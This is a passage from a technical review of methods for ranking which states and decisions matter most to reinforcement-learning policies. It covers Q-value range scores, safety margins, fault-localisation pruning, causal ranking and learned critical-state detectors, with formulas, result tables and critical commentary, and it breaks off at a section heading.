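Amir and Amir propose combining the scores of several agents to reduce the blind spot. This only helps if at least one agent has learned about the danger. It also means the explanation is no longer only about the policy under study, since a state that ranks highly because of another agent's Q-values may have played no special part in how that policy learned to act.

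### Ranking whole runs

The scores so far apply to single states. Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, average them over a run, so that an investigator can choose which complete runs to show. They found that the Q-value range alone often chose poor runs, and they multiplied it by a second factor meant to measure closeness to the goal:

$$I(\tau) = \frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_{s \in \tau}\left(\max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)\right)\left|\frac{V(s)}{V(s_{\text{final}})}\right|.$$

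Here $|\tau|$ is the number of steps in the run and $s_{\text{final}}$ is the goal state. The researchers collected good and bad runs from throughout training and examined the five that each score ranked highest. In LunarLander the agent must land a spacecraft within 1,000 steps, and in Acrobot it must swing a two-part pendulum to a certain height as quickly as possible.

| Score | LunarLander: average reward | LunarLander: average steps | Acrobot: average reward |
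|---|---|---|---|
| Range alone | 116.87 | 1,000 | −69.0 |
| Range × advantage of the chosen action over the average one, in standard deviations | 188.12 | 433.2 | −69.0 |
| Range × certainty of the policy (from low entropy) | 121.27 | 871 | −72.2 |
| Range × closeness to the goal | 207.13 | 319.2 | −67.8 |

The new score selected much better runs in LunarLander and slightly better ones in Acrobot. This is not very surprising, because $V(s)$ is an estimate of future return, so multiplying by it favours runs that were going well. The range performed poorly, but it may still have measured the stakes correctly. A spacecraft that hovers until time runs out may be one bad move from a crash for all 1,000 steps, and its average range would then be high.

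The second factor doesn't always measure closeness to the goal, either. In Acrobot, the agent loses one point at every step, so accurate state values are negative and approach zero as the pendulum nears the goal. The absolute value of the ratio is therefore largest when the pendulum is far from the goal.

Clifford and colleagues also took the best run found with each score, forced a different action at each state along it, and let the policy continue from there. Every departure from the runs chosen with the new score led to a lower reward in LunarLander and a longer run in Acrobot, while some departures from the runs chosen with the range did better than the original. This confirms that the runs chosen with the new score were good ones. The experiments had no human participants, so they did not test whether seeing these runs helps people understand the policy.

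The researchers concede that the method is also less useful for a fully trained agent, because almost all its runs are similarly good. They suggest looking for the few critical states within a single run instead, which again requires a score for individual decisions.

### Comparing the scores with measured losses

One can test such a score by making the policy deviate and measuring what it loses. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, define the true criticality of a moment $t$ as the average reduction in return when the agent takes $n$ random actions in a row:

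$$c(t,n;\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_t] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi'(t,n)}[G_t].$$

The policy $\pi'(t,n)$ acts at random for $n$ steps from time $t$ and otherwise follows $\pi$. The researchers estimated the difference by repeatedly replaying the game from time $t$ with random actions until the average loss was 95% likely to be within 0.2 of the true value.

If $n = 1$, the values are accurate, and the policy always takes the best action, this loss equals the best-minus-mean score. A larger $n$ also captures groups of decisions that matter together, such as those in the 40 steps during which a Pong paddle can drift out of reach of the ball.

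The measurement is too slow to run while an agent is acting, so Grushin and colleagues tested how well a fast score could approximate it. For agents trained with APE-X, which learns Q-values, they used the range of Q-values. For agents trained with A3C, which learns action probabilities, they used the difference between the largest and smallest log-probability. (If a policy's probabilities are proportional to $\exp(Q/\alpha)$, this difference equals the Q-value range divided by $\alpha$.) They ran 1,000 games for each agent and compared the fast score with the measured loss at one moment in each game.

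The fast scores were poor guides to the importance of individual moments. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024), a longer account of the work, describes the relationship between the scores and measured loss as noisy and weak. In Beamrider, a game about shooting enemy ships, many of the highest-scoring moments had a measured loss of about zero for up to four random actions. In Pong, an A3C agent won almost every point but seemed to underrate a whole range of situations with middling scores, so excellent play doesn't guarantee that an agent's scores measure importance well.

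The length of the disturbance also mattered. For the A3C agent in Beamrider, one random action did little harm unless the score was above 5, but sixteen random actions in a row, about a second of play, usually did noticeable harm even when the score was as low as 1.

Grushin and colleagues therefore use the fast score to look up a safety margin, which is the number of random actions the agent can take before its expected loss exceeds a chosen limit. For each value of the score and each $n$, they find the loss that 95% of the measured cases stay below, and base the margin on that bound. This allows for many of the cases where the score is low but the danger is high. On games they had set aside for checking, the bounds held in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the game, the agent and $n$. However, if a score misses many dangerous moments, the margins become small even in safe ones.

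In Beamrider, one step before the agent's ship was destroyed, the score was among the top 5% of all values in 22% of games for the APE-X agent and 47% for the A3C agent. A score unrelated to danger would be that high in about 5% of games. The researchers suggest that a human who supervised only the top 5% of moments might prevent almost half of the A3C agent's losses. They did not test this with a human, and one step of an Atari game lasts a fraction of a second, which would leave little time to react.

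The results for earlier steps are less encouraging for the APE-X agent. With a loss limit of 0.5, its margin averaged 0.97 random actions over the whole game and 0.99 four steps before destruction, so there was no early warning. The A3C agent's margin did fall in time, from an average of 3.09 over the whole game to 0.82 four steps before destruction.

True criticality, the measured loss from acting randomly, is itself an imperfect standard. If the policy is about to destroy its own ship, random actions can hardly do worse, so true criticality is low even though help is urgently needed. The fast score may still be high, because the agent has learned from similar situations in which its actions made a difference. Grushin and colleagues consider this an advantage of the fast score, though it depends on the agent having met such situations in training.

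A competent policy also doesn't usually err by choosing random actions. *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (Ciftci, Kang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the effect of small deviations from the intended action. The researchers use robot arms that learn by imitating demonstrations, and train a second program to add slight disturbances that make the robot fail. A state is critical if the worst small disturbance there makes failure much more likely. The disturbances have a fixed maximum size, which excludes violent swerves.

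When a robot picked up a hammer, Ciftci and colleagues' measure peaked as the gripper lined up with the handle, just before contact. The variance of the Q-values and the best-minus-mean score missed this phase and peaked during contact instead. Ciftci and colleagues attribute the difference partly to those scores averaging over all possible actions, which requires accurate Q-values even for actions far from anything the robot would do.

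They then used each score to decide how much weight each demonstrated state should receive in training, and tested the resulting policies 100 times on each of four simulated tasks:

| Weighting of states | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Equal | 48.5% |
| Variance of Q-values | 49.2% |
| Best minus mean | 46.0% |
| Worst small disturbance | 61.5% |

Best-minus-mean weighting raised the success rate for stacking cubes from 68% to 74% and for hammering from 61% to 67%, but lowered it for turning a tap from 39% to 33% and for inserting a peg from 26% to 10%. The disturbance measure beat equal weighting on every task except peg insertion, where its success rate was 25%. Better training is only indirect evidence that a score identifies the critical states, and these policies learned by imitation instead of from rewards. The disturbance measure also takes more work, because the second program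 has to cause failures in a simulator or on a real robot before anyone can compute a score.

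## Ranking decisions by replacing them with a default action

An investigator who doesn't trust a policy's own estimates can instead override some of its choices and see whether it still succeeds. Grushin and colleagues replaced choices with random actions to check their fast scores. Pouget and colleagues based a method for ranking decisions on the same idea.

Pouget and colleagues base the method on the conjecture that, of the $n$ decisions in a run, only a small subset "delivers value over selecting a simple default action". A default action is a substitute that takes no skill, such as repeating the agent's previous action. A car on a long straight road needs thousands of correct steering decisions, but holding the wheel still would be correct for nearly all of them. Those decisions therefore add almost no value over the default, even though a wrong one could be fatal.

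The Q-value range, by contrast, is large all along such a road because the agent could swerve. The comparison with a default action leaves out the swerve unless the default is itself a swerve.

### A method from software debugging

Spectrum-based fault localisation is a family of techniques for finding bugs in programs. Programmers run a program on many test inputs and record which lines of code ran in each test and whether the output was right. A line is suspicious if it runs in most of the failing tests and few of the passing ones. A formula turns these counts into a score for each line, and the programmer inspects the most suspicious lines first.

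Suppose 10 tests fail and 90 pass, and a line of code runs in nine of the failing tests and one of the passing ones. The Ochiai formula, from a 1957 study of flatfish around Japan, divides the number of failing tests that ran the line by the geometric mean of the total number of failing tests and the total number of tests that ran the line. The line scores $9/\sqrt{10 \times 10} = 0.9$, close to the maximum of 1.

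Pouget and colleagues treat a state like a line of code. They check whether the policy made its own choice in that state or the default action took over, which corresponds to checking whether a line ran. They then check whether the run met some condition, such as reaching a certain reward, which corresponds to checking whether the program's output was right.

### Runs with some choices replaced

The investigator must choose five settings: the number of runs, the condition for passing, the default action, the mutation rate and the state abstraction. The mutation rate is the probability of replacing the policy's choice in a state the run has not yet visited. The state abstraction is a rule for treating similar states as one.

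Besides Atari games, Pouget and colleagues used two small tasks. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it, and earns 1 point per step for up to 200 steps. In their version of MiniGrid, the agent crosses a 7-by-7 grid through the only gap in a wall, and its reward shrinks the longer it takes. The settings for CartPole and Pong show how the choices vary:

| Setting | CartPole | Pong |
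|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Condition for passing | Reward of at least 200 | Reward of at least 0 |
| Default action | Repeat the last action | Repeat the last action |
| Mutation rate | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| State abstraction | Round the numbers and drop their signs | Shrink the screen to 18 × 14 grey pixels |

When the agent first reaches an abstract state in a run, the algorithm marks that state for replacement with a probability equal to the mutation rate. The agent takes the default action if the state is marked and follows the policy otherwise. This choice holds for every later visit to the state in the same run, and the algorithm chooses again in the next run. At the end of each run, the algorithm labels it as a pass or a fail.

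Making the draws during the run avoids wasted effort, because most of the states an investigator might choose to alter beforehand would be ones that the agent never reaches. The forced actions also push the agent into some states that the policy normally avoids, so the procedure covers those too.

The mutation rate and the passing condition need to suit each other. If the computer replaces too many choices, or the condition is too strict, nearly every run fails and the counts can't distinguish one state from another. If it replaces too few, it hardly tests any replacements. Pouget and colleagues therefore adjusted the settings by hand until passes and fails were fairly balanced.

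A yes-or-no condition also discards information. In Pong, a run that ends one point ahead counts the same as one that ends ten ahead. Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that decisions get no credit if they matter only after the agent has earned enough to pass.

### What state abstraction keeps and loses

The method compares runs that took the default action in a state with runs that didn't, so it needs many visits to each state. In CartPole, the state consists of continuous measurements and practically never recurs exactly. Rounding the measurements groups similar states together, and each group recurs often enough for the comparison.

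Dropping the signs goes further by treating a pole that leans left like one that leans right, which makes sense for a symmetrical task. But the CartPole abstraction drops the sign of each number separately, so it also merges a right-leaning pole that is falling with one that is swinging back up. These situations may differ a great deal in how urgently they need a correct push, but the method gives them the same score.

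In Atari games, the abstraction still leaves too many states. An image of 252 pixels with nine levels of brightness can take about $10^{240}$ forms, and a thousand runs can visit only a tiny fraction of them, so the agent keeps meeting states that have no score. The worst case was Boxing. When Pouget and colleagues tested the ranking on it, 75% of the states the agent visited were new, and the agent recovered only 30% of the original performance.

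### From counts to scores

For each abstract state, the method keeps four counts, using only the runs that visited it. The first letter of each subscript shows whether the policy's action was executed ($e$) or not ($n$), and the second shows whether the run passed ($p$) or failed ($f$). Imagine a state that 100 runs visited:

| Action taken in the state | Runs that passed | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
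| The policy's own | $a_{ep} = 45$ | $a_{ef} = 5$ |
| The default | $a_{np} = 10$ | $a_{nf} = 40$ |

The policy's own action led to a pass in 90% of the runs, compared with only 20% for the default. The decision is clearly important, so a useful formula should give this state a high score.

Pouget and colleagues print the formulas in the form that programmers use for finding bugs:

$$\text{Ochiai} = \frac{a_{ef}}{\sqrt{(a_{ef}+a_{nf})(a_{ef}+a_{ep})}}, \qquad \text{Tarantula} = \frac{\dfrac{a_{ef}}{a_{ef}+a_{nf}}}{\dfrac{a_{ef}}{a_{ef}+a_{nf}}+\dfrac{a_{ep}}{a_{ep}+a_{np}}}.$$

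Inserting the counts gives an Ochiai score of $5/\sqrt{45 \times 50} = 0.11$ and a Tarantula score of 0.12, both very low. The formulas look for lines of code that go along with failure, whereas here the investigator wants choices that go along with success. Swapping pass and fail corrects this:

$$\text{Ochiai}' = \frac{a_{ep}}{\sqrt{(a_{ep}+a_{np})(a_{ep}+a_{ef})}}, \qquad \text{Tarantula}' = \frac{\dfrac{a_{ep}}{a_{ep}+a_{np}}}{\dfrac{a_{ep}}{a_{ep}+a_{np}}+\dfrac{a_{ef}}{a_{ef}+a_{nf}}}.$$

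The Ochiai score becomes $45/\sqrt{55 \times 50} = 0.86$. For comparison, take a neutral state in which 30 runs pass and 20 fail whichever action the agent takes:

| Formula | Important state | Neutral state |
|---|---|---|
| Ochiai as printed | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Ochiai with pass and fail swapped | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| Tarantula as printed | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Tarantula with pass and fail swapped | 0.88 | 0.50 |

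As printed, both formulas rank the neutral state above the important one. Pouget and colleagues report that CartPole states score highly when the pole is close to falling, so their published rankings make sense only if high scores mean what they do in the swapped versions.

Pouget and colleagues also used two other formulas, Zoltar and Wong-II. With pass and fail swapped, Wong-II is $a_{ep} - a_{ef}$, which gives the important state a score of 40. It doesn't use the results from the default action, so a state can score highly just because it comes up often. If 500 runs took the policy's own action in a neutral state and 60% of them passed, the state's Wong-II score would be $300 - 200 = 100$.

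Once every visited state has a score, the method sorts the states from highest to lowest. Ranking took about half an hour for most Atari games and under ten minutes for CartPole. It requires no retraining, and the time grows in proportion to the number of runs.

### Pruned policies as a test

Nobody knows the true ranking of states in a game like Pong, so Pouget and colleagues tested theirs indirectly. They built pruned policies, which keep the original choices in the top-ranked states and take the default action everywhere else. They began by replacing every choice, then restored the original choices in order of rank. If the ranking is good, performance should recover after they restore the choices in only a few states.

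They counted performance as recovered when the pruned policy reached 90% of the original's reward. For Atari games they measured this on a scale where random play counts as 0% and the original policy as 100%, and they cut every game off after 600 steps. The results varied enormously:

| Environment | States that kept the original choice | Steps that used the original policy |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 10% | 54% |
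| DemonAttack | 20% | 98% |
| Pong | 21% | 42% |
| CartPole | 31% | 22% |
| MiniGrid | 49% | 76% |
| Riverraid | 95% | 99% |

In six of the 23 Atari games, no pruned policy reached 90%. One cause is that pruned policies take the default action in every state without a score, so performance may stay low even when they take the original action in every ranked state. Such a failure can result from too few runs or a poor abstraction, so it doesn't prove that the game requires many decisions.

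Pouget and colleagues write in their introduction that pruned policies do well with the default action in most states, "often 90% of the states". In the table, only Breakout fits that description. Pruned policies recovered even half of the original performance while keeping the original policy's actions in a tenth of the states or fewer in only four of the 25 environments: CartPole, Pong, Breakout and Berzerk.

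The two columns differ because the share of states counts each abstract state once, no matter how often the agent visits it. In DemonAttack, the top fifth of the states accounts for 98% of the steps. Replacing the choices in the other four fifths barely affects an actual game, because the agent is hardly ever in those states. Some of them are probably in the ranking only because forced actions took the agent there.

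CartPole shows the opposite pattern. The pole is rarely close to falling, so the states that kept the policy's original actions make up 31% of the ranking but only 22% of the steps, or about 44 of 200 decisions.

The share of states that must be restored also depends on how finely the abstraction divides them. Pouget and colleagues tried a second abstraction for Breakout that records only the positions of the ball and the paddle. To recover half of the original performance, they had to restore 40% of the states, compared with 10% under the first abstraction, but the policy made its own choice in 41% of the steps, compared with 54%. The policy therefore looked harder to prune when measured by states but easier when measured by steps.

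The conjecture is about the $n$ decisions in a run, so the share of steps is the better test. The CartPole results support it fairly well. In Pong, 42% of 600 steps is about 250 decisions, which is fewer than the policy normally makes but still far too many for a person to study one by one. The DemonAttack and Riverraid results don't support the conjecture.

However, the share of steps can overstate the number of important decisions. If the policy moves the paddle up for ten steps in a row in top-ranked states, all ten count as the policy's own choices, even though repeating the previous action would have produced the last nine.

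Two reporting choices also make the ranking look better than it is. Pouget and colleagues scored the states with all four formulas and reported whichever gave the best result at each point. They also reported the best performance reached by restoring up to a given share of the states, because restoring more states can make a pruned policy worse. One restored choice may lead the agent into an area where the default action fails.

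They also compared their ranking with a random one. The random ranking always needed more states to recover half of the performance, but in five of the 21 Atari games where both succeeded, it did so with the original policy acting in fewer steps. In BattleZone, the original policy acted in 42% of the steps under the random ranking, compared with 76% under the method's own ranking. A short list of top-ranked states therefore does not always show that the method has isolated the decisions that matter.

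### Random actions as the default

Repeating the last action, unlike choosing a random one, still depends partly on the policy, because the policy usually chose the action being repeated. If the policy starts moving the Pong paddle up and the default replaces its actions for the next five steps, the paddle keeps moving up.

Pouget and colleagues repeated many of their experiments with random actions as the default. The shares of steps needed to recover 90% of performance changed as follows:

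| Environment | Default: repeat the last action | Default: random action |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 22% | 61% |
| Pong | 42% | 96% |
| Breakout | 54% | 95% |
| MiniGrid | 76% | 72% |

In ten of the 17 Atari games in this part of the study, 90% of the performance was recovered, and nine of those ten required the original policy in at least 95% of the steps. Berzerk, Q\*bert and Riverraid reached 90% with the first default but not with the second. In Phoenix, by contrast, the share of steps that required the original policy dropped by 26 percentage points, to 71%.

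Pouget and colleagues say that the switch generally worsened the results but often made little difference or even helped. This understates the harm at the 90% level. If the number of decisions that matter is small only when the default is to repeat the previous action, then much of a policy's skill may lie in choosing actions that will remain good for a while. Such a policy makes few important changes of action, but acting arbitrarily between those changes would hurt its performance.

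The slight improvement in MiniGrid may occur because random actions break loops. An agent that repeats a left turn spins on the spot, and if the default action applies in every direction it faces, it never stops.

The right default depends on the purpose of the ranking. Someone testing a car's policy might choose "continue driving forwards" as the default and a crash as the outcome. The ranking would then show which of the policy's decisions most influenced whether the car crashed, compared with driving straight on. The investigator would need a different default to find where a sudden swerve would be most dangerous.

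### Two CartPole policies compared

A ranking can also help explain why one policy is better than another. Pouget and colleagues compared their CartPole policy, which always earned the maximum of 200, with a policy that averaged 97 because they had stopped its training early. They ranked the states with the Tarantula formula and checked how often the two policies chose the same action. The policies agreed 80% of the time in the top-ranked tenth of states, compared with about 64% over all states. They disagreed a great deal in the tenth of states that came up most often.

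Pouget and colleagues suggest that the weaker policy had already learned what to do in the most important states and needed only fine-tuning in the others, which would be useful to know during training. But CartPole has only two actions, so two random policies would agree half the time. Even in the top tenth of states, the weaker policy chose a different action from the better one in a fifth of cases, and some of these differences may have let the pole fall.

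If the explanation is right, it also complicates the conjecture. The weaker policy earns less than half the reward, so the decisions in lower-ranked states must matter when the agent gets them badly wrong. A low rank means only that repeating the last action in that state does little harm. The weaker policy may often choose a worse action, such as pushing the cart the wrong way.

### Whether pruning makes a policy easier to understand

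One of Pouget and colleagues' illustrations shows the agent walking through the MiniGrid wall to its goal and marks the states where it took the default action. The viewer can ignore those states and concentrate on the rest. Pouget and colleagues also propose using the ranking to choose which decisions to explain with a saliency map or another method for explaining single actions.

They accept, though, that showing a benefit for interpretability would require a user study, which they did not run. Their experiments measure how much reward a pruned policy earns, not whether a person can predict its behaviour or find its faults. A pruned policy also isn't simpler to write down, because it still contains the whole original network, along with a list of the states in which to use it.

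The pruned policy also behaves differently from the original because it reaches different states. An explanation based on it is therefore open to the same objection as a distilled decision tree. The ranking avoids part of this problem because a person can use it to select moments from the original policy's runs.

### Estimating the causal effect of a decision

The debugging formulas' scores have no natural meaning. A Tarantula score of 0.88, for example, doesn't show how much reward depends on a decision. McNamee and Chockler (2021), in *Causal policy ranking*, replace the formulas with an estimate of the reward itself. They start from a philosophical idea, which they trace to David Hume and David Lewis, that one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first.

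For a policy, this means comparing what happens after the chosen action with what would have happened after another one. If the agent takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ at time $t$, the causal effect of that decision is

$$C(s_t,a_t) = V_{\pi,a_t}(s_0) - \mathbb{E}_{a'_t \sim \pi_{\text{rand}}}\left[V_{\pi,a'_t}(s_0)\right].$$

The first term is the expected return from the start of the run if the agent takes $a_t$ at time $t$ and follows its policy at all other times. The second is the average expected return if it takes a random action at time $t$ instead. The difference can be negative if $a_t$ is a bad choice.

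Everything before time $t$ is the same in both terms, so for a run that has reached $s_t$, the difference between them is the Q-value of the chosen action minus the average Q-value, discounted back to the start if the task uses a discount. Apart from the discount, this equals the best-minus-mean score of Huang and colleagues whenever the policy picks the best action. However, McNamee and Chockler estimate the effect from runs and don't need the policy to supply Q-values.

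The four counts from the debugging method give a similar estimate. If a pass scores 1 and a fail 0, the policy's own action in the earlier example scores $45/50 - 10/50 = 0.7$ higher on average than the default action, so it raises the chance of passing by 70 percentage points. In the neutral state the difference is zero. The comparison is fair because the runs that take the default action are chosen at random.

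But the 0.7 describes a policy that is already impaired, because the computer also replaces its choices in other states during the same runs. It also covers every visit to the state in a run, whereas the causal formula changes a single decision. If the pole wobbles ten times in a run, the policy may pass through the same abstract state each time, and replacing its choice all ten times is much worse than replacing it once.

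McNamee and Chockler compared their ranking with the debugging method in 20 MiniGrid environments where the agent has to reach a goal without falling into lava. They used random actions as the alternative for both methods, and again built pruned policies from the rankings. Overall, the two methods recovered performance about equally well, as McNamee and Chockler acknowledge. The advantage of their method is that a person can read its score as an amount of reward.

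The experiment was preliminary and used small environments, so it leaves open whether causal estimates would be reliable in a game with many more states. Estimating a small effect on a highly variable return requires many runs. The formula also evaluates decisions one at a time, so it misses groups of decisions that matter only together. *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking* (Levin and Chockler, 2024) therefore ranks clusters of states instead.

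### Explaining how a chosen condition came about

The rankings above cover a policy's behaviour over many runs, but someone who has watched an agent win or crash may want to know which actions in that one run led to the result. *Backward Explanations via Redefinition of Predicates* (Saulières, Cooper and Dupin de Saint-Cyr, 2024) describes a method for this, called history explanation via predicates.

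A predicate is a condition that is true or false in a state, such as "the agent has reached the goal" or "the agent has fallen into a hole". The user picks a predicate that is true at the end of the run, and the method scores each action by how much it raised the probability of that condition. The condition does not have to be related to reward. In Connect Four, a game in which players drop tokens into columns and try to line up four, one predicate was having more tokens in the middle column than at the start of the analyzed part of the game.

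Let $p_d(s,a)$ be the probability that condition $d$ holds after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy for $k$ more steps. The importance of the action is

$$\text{imp}(s,a) = p_d(s,a) - \frac{1}{|A(s)|-1}\sum_{a' \neq a} p_d(s,a'),$$

where $A(s)$ is the set of available actions. The score lies between −1 and 1. It closely resembles the causal effect of McNamee and Chockler, with the probability of a condition in place of the return. The average leaves out the chosen action, which changes only the scale of the score if every state has the same number of actions.

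In Frozen Lake, one of the test problems, an agent crosses slippery ice. It moves in its chosen direction with a probability of 0.6 and slips to either side with a probability of 0.2 each. Suppose the goal is the next square to the right, and consider only the immediate move, so that $k = 0$. Going right reaches the goal with a probability of 0.6. Going up or down reaches it with a probability of 0.2, because the agent may slip to the right, and going left never reaches it. The importance of going right is its probability of success minus the average for the other three actions, or $0.6 - (0.2 + 0.2 + 0)/3 \approx 0.47$.

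A larger $k$ would normally lower the score, because the policy gets more chances to recover from a wrong move. Saulières and colleagues let the policy continue for four steps in the run they analysed, and the last move before the win scored only 0.114.

### Exact calculation and its cost

Exact scores require the transition function, which gives the probability of every possible next state after each action. If this function is available, an investigator can calculate the consequences of replacing a decision instead of estimating them from runs. Saulières and colleagues also assume that the policy is deterministic.

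Two other methods take advantage of this. *COOL-MC* (2026) studies a policy for ordering blood platelets, which spoil quickly. It replaces one action with another wherever the policy would choose it, builds a new model of all the states the policy can then reach, and recalculates probabilities such as the chance of running out of stock. This shows what the replaced action contributes overall, but doesn't rank the individual states where the policy takes it. *Test Where Decisions Matter* (2024) ranks states by how much the decision there affects expected performance or safety, then tests the policy in the top-ranked ones. When the policy makes an unsafe decision, the next round gives more importance to the states that lead to that decision.

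The computation needed for exact scores grows quickly with the number of possible futures. In Frozen Lake, each move can have three results, so four moves can unfold in up to 81 ways and 12 moves in up to 531,441. In an earlier paper, Saulières and colleagues proved that computing the importance score is #W[1]-hard when the number of steps is the parameter, so researchers don't expect to find a general method whose running time avoids this kind of rapid growth as the number of steps increases. For long runs, one has to sample some possible futures and accept approximate scores.

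### Working backwards through a long run

The 2024 paper gets around this by looking only a few steps ahead at a time. The method starts with the last few actions of the run and finds the one that most increased the chance of meeting the user's condition. It then turns the state before that action into a new condition, examines the few actions that led up to it, and repeats the process towards the start of the run.

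Saulières and colleagues illustrate this with a man called Bob who is no longer hungry at the end of the day. Eating was the most important of his most recent actions. Before eating, Bob was hungry and had a full fridge, and the method next traces that situation back to his shopping trip. The explanation leaves out watching television and taking a nap.

The new condition should include only the relevant features of the earlier state, leaving out details such as Bob's mood and the amount of fuel in the car, which have nothing to do with dinner. The method therefore looks for a small set of features that is sufficient by itself. Among all states that share those features, at least a chosen proportion must offer as good a chance of meeting the next condition as the actual state did. Finding such a set is also a hard counting problem, but the running time depends mainly on the number of features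 in a state. With that number fixed, the running time no longer grows explosively with the length of the run. To save more time, Saulières and colleagues checked each candidate set against only ten sampled states.

In demonstrations on single runs of three problems, the method took between 2 and 13 seconds to produce each explanation. In a Connect Four game that the agent won, it selected four of the agent's 12 moves. Three of these helped build the winning diagonal, although the method had taken the win itself into account only in the last three moves.

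The selected move nearest the end scored 0.726, meaning it made a win far more likely than the alternatives would have. The other three were scored on the intermediate conditions they were meant to bring about, and received 0.113, 0.003 and 0.003. The method selects the best action in each stretch even when it is barely better than the others, and one action it selected in Frozen Lake scored 0.0.

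The scores fell because the intermediate conditions became too specific. In Connect Four, the second condition fixed the position of every token on the board once the height of each column was known. Almost no action makes such an exact position likely, so the differences between actions are close to zero. Saulières and colleagues also warn that an action chosen several stages back is only a possible cause of a possible cause, so it may be only weakly connected to the outcome the user asked about.

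## Learning which steps determine the result

Replaying a decision many times gives a score for that decision only, and the debugging formulas give no score to states that the test runs never reached. A trained network can estimate the importance of states that were not in its training data. Some of these networks learn to predict the results of recorded runs, and researchers then check which steps the predictions depend on. Others are trained by interfering with the policy's actions during play and checking whether the result changes.

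### Predicting the result of a recorded run

In *EDGE*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict the outcome of an agent's run. Their method needs only recorded states, actions and final rewards, so it works without access to the policy network or its Q-values. For Pong, they collected 21,500 runs of one agent, each up to 200 steps long, and the model predicted whether the agent had won or lost.

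The model starts with a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a summary forward. It converts each step $t$ of run $i$ into a short list of numbers, $h_t^{(i)}$. A second, small network converts the summary after the last step into another list, $e^{(i)}$, which describes the whole run.

These lists go into a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives similar outputs to similar inputs. It assigns every step a single number made up of two components:

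$$f = \alpha_t f_{\text{step}} + \alpha_e f_{\text{run}}.$$

Two steps have similar values of $f_{\text{step}}$ if their lists $h$ are similar, even if the steps come from different runs. Likewise, two runs have similar values of $f_{\text{run}}$ if their $e$ are similar. Comparing all 4.3 million steps would take far too long, so Guo and colleagues summarised them with 100 representative points.

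Finally, the model adds up the numbers for all $T$ steps of a run, each multiplied by a weight:

$$y^{(i)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t f_t^{(i)} + \text{noise}.$$

This form applies to numerical rewards. For wins and losses, the model converts such sums into probabilities. The weight $w_t$ is the importance of step $t$. On Pong runs set aside for testing, the model predicted the winner correctly 99.9% of the time.

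The weights are easy to read, but they are the same for every run. Step 150 has one importance score, even though the ball may be next to the agent's paddle at that step in one game and next to the opponent's in another. Guo and colleagues partly compensate by also marking the steps in each run that the Gaussian process treats as closely related to the top-weighted ones. According to the supplement to *EDGE*, a version with separate weights for each run had slightly lower fidelity.

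The recurrent network's summary at step 150 also contains information about the first 149 steps, so a high weight on that summary doesn't prove that anything important happened at step 150.

### Finding critical frames in a video

Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, work without a record of the agent's actions. Their Deep State Identifier consists of two networks. A predictor $G$ estimates the return from the frames of a video, and a detector gives each frame a number between 0 and 1. These numbers form a mask $m$. Multiplying each frame by its number fades out the frames with low scores. The detector learns to minimise

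$$\lambda_s\,\ell\big(G(s \circ m),\, y\big) + \lambda_r \lVert m \rVert_1 - \lambda_v\,\ell\big(G(s \circ (1-m)),\, y\big),$$

where $s$ is the sequence of frames, $y$ is the true return, $\ell$ is the predictor's error, and the three values of $\lambda$ set the weight of each term. The first term makes the detector keep the frames that the predictor needs. The middle term penalises large masks, since the detector could otherwise keep everything. The last term rewards the detector when the predictor does badly on the faded frames alone, which discourages it from leaving useful frames among them.

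Liu and colleagues tested the method in a MiniGrid task where the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a ball. They labelled the critical states by hand, choosing moments such as picking up the key and opening doors. The detector's F1 score, which combines missed states and false alarms into one number, was 80.28%. It was 68.98% when they trained the detector with the first term alone.

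The scores also reflected how the steps of the task depend on one another. Opening an ordinary door scored an average of 67% before the agent had the key and 81% afterwards. But ordinary states still scored about 50% to 57%, so the detector didn't separate critical states from the rest very sharply. Agreement with human labels shows that the detector matches people's intuitions about the task, but not that it is faithful to the policy.

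In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained the detector to distinguish two policies. Both reached the ball, but one always entered a wrong room after picking up the key. The detector gave its highest scores to the frames in that room. This method is useful for comparing policies that both succeed. The result also illustrates that a mask of this kind finds whatever distinguishes one label from another.

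### Why a step can predict the result without causing it

Once the ball has passed the agent's paddle in Pong, the frame predicts a lost point with certainty, but no action can change the result. In one losing game, Guo and colleagues' model highlighted the last few steps, in which the agent missed the ball. They interpreted this as the agent being caught out of position. That may well be true, but the moves that put the paddle out of position came before the highlighted steps.

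These methods can also make the opposite error and overlook steps that matter. Suppose a policy always returns slow balls correctly. Those steps look the same in games it wins and games it loses, so they don't help predict the winner. A wrong move there would still lose the point, but the recordings contain no such mistakes to learn from. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) raises the related concern that the fidelity of these methods depends heavily on the quality of the recorded runs and that their ability to judge unseen states is limited.

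Researchers can test whether a ranking has found steps that matter by forcing the agent to act randomly at the top-ranked steps and counting how many more games it loses. Several papers call this an adversarial attack. When Liu and colleagues did this at the 30 highest-scoring frames in Pong, the win rate fell by 77.67 percentage points. Random actions at 30 randomly chosen frames lowered it by 54.88 points, so choosing frames by their scores added 22.79 points to the drop.

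The detector did worse when they applied it to policies it had not learned from:

| Policy under test | Random frames | Detector trained on one policy | Detector trained on several policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original | −54.88 | −77.67 | −85.90 |
| Different random seed | −63.32 | −30.67 | −85.45 |
| Different amount of training | −50.23 | −30.57 | −83.72 |
| Different network design | −49.85 | −39.55 | −76.50 |

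The numbers are changes in the win rate, in percentage points. For all three kinds of unfamiliar policy, the frames chosen by the detector trained on one policy lowered the win rate less than randomly chosen frames did. Liu and colleagues suggest that each policy visits its own range of states, so a detector needs recordings from several policies to cover the game. A detector that had learned what one policy's wins and losses typically look like would also be expected to fail in this way.

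The supplement to *EDGE* reports cases in which an explanation accounted well for the predictor's output but had low fidelity to the agent.

### Randomising actions while keeping the return unchanged

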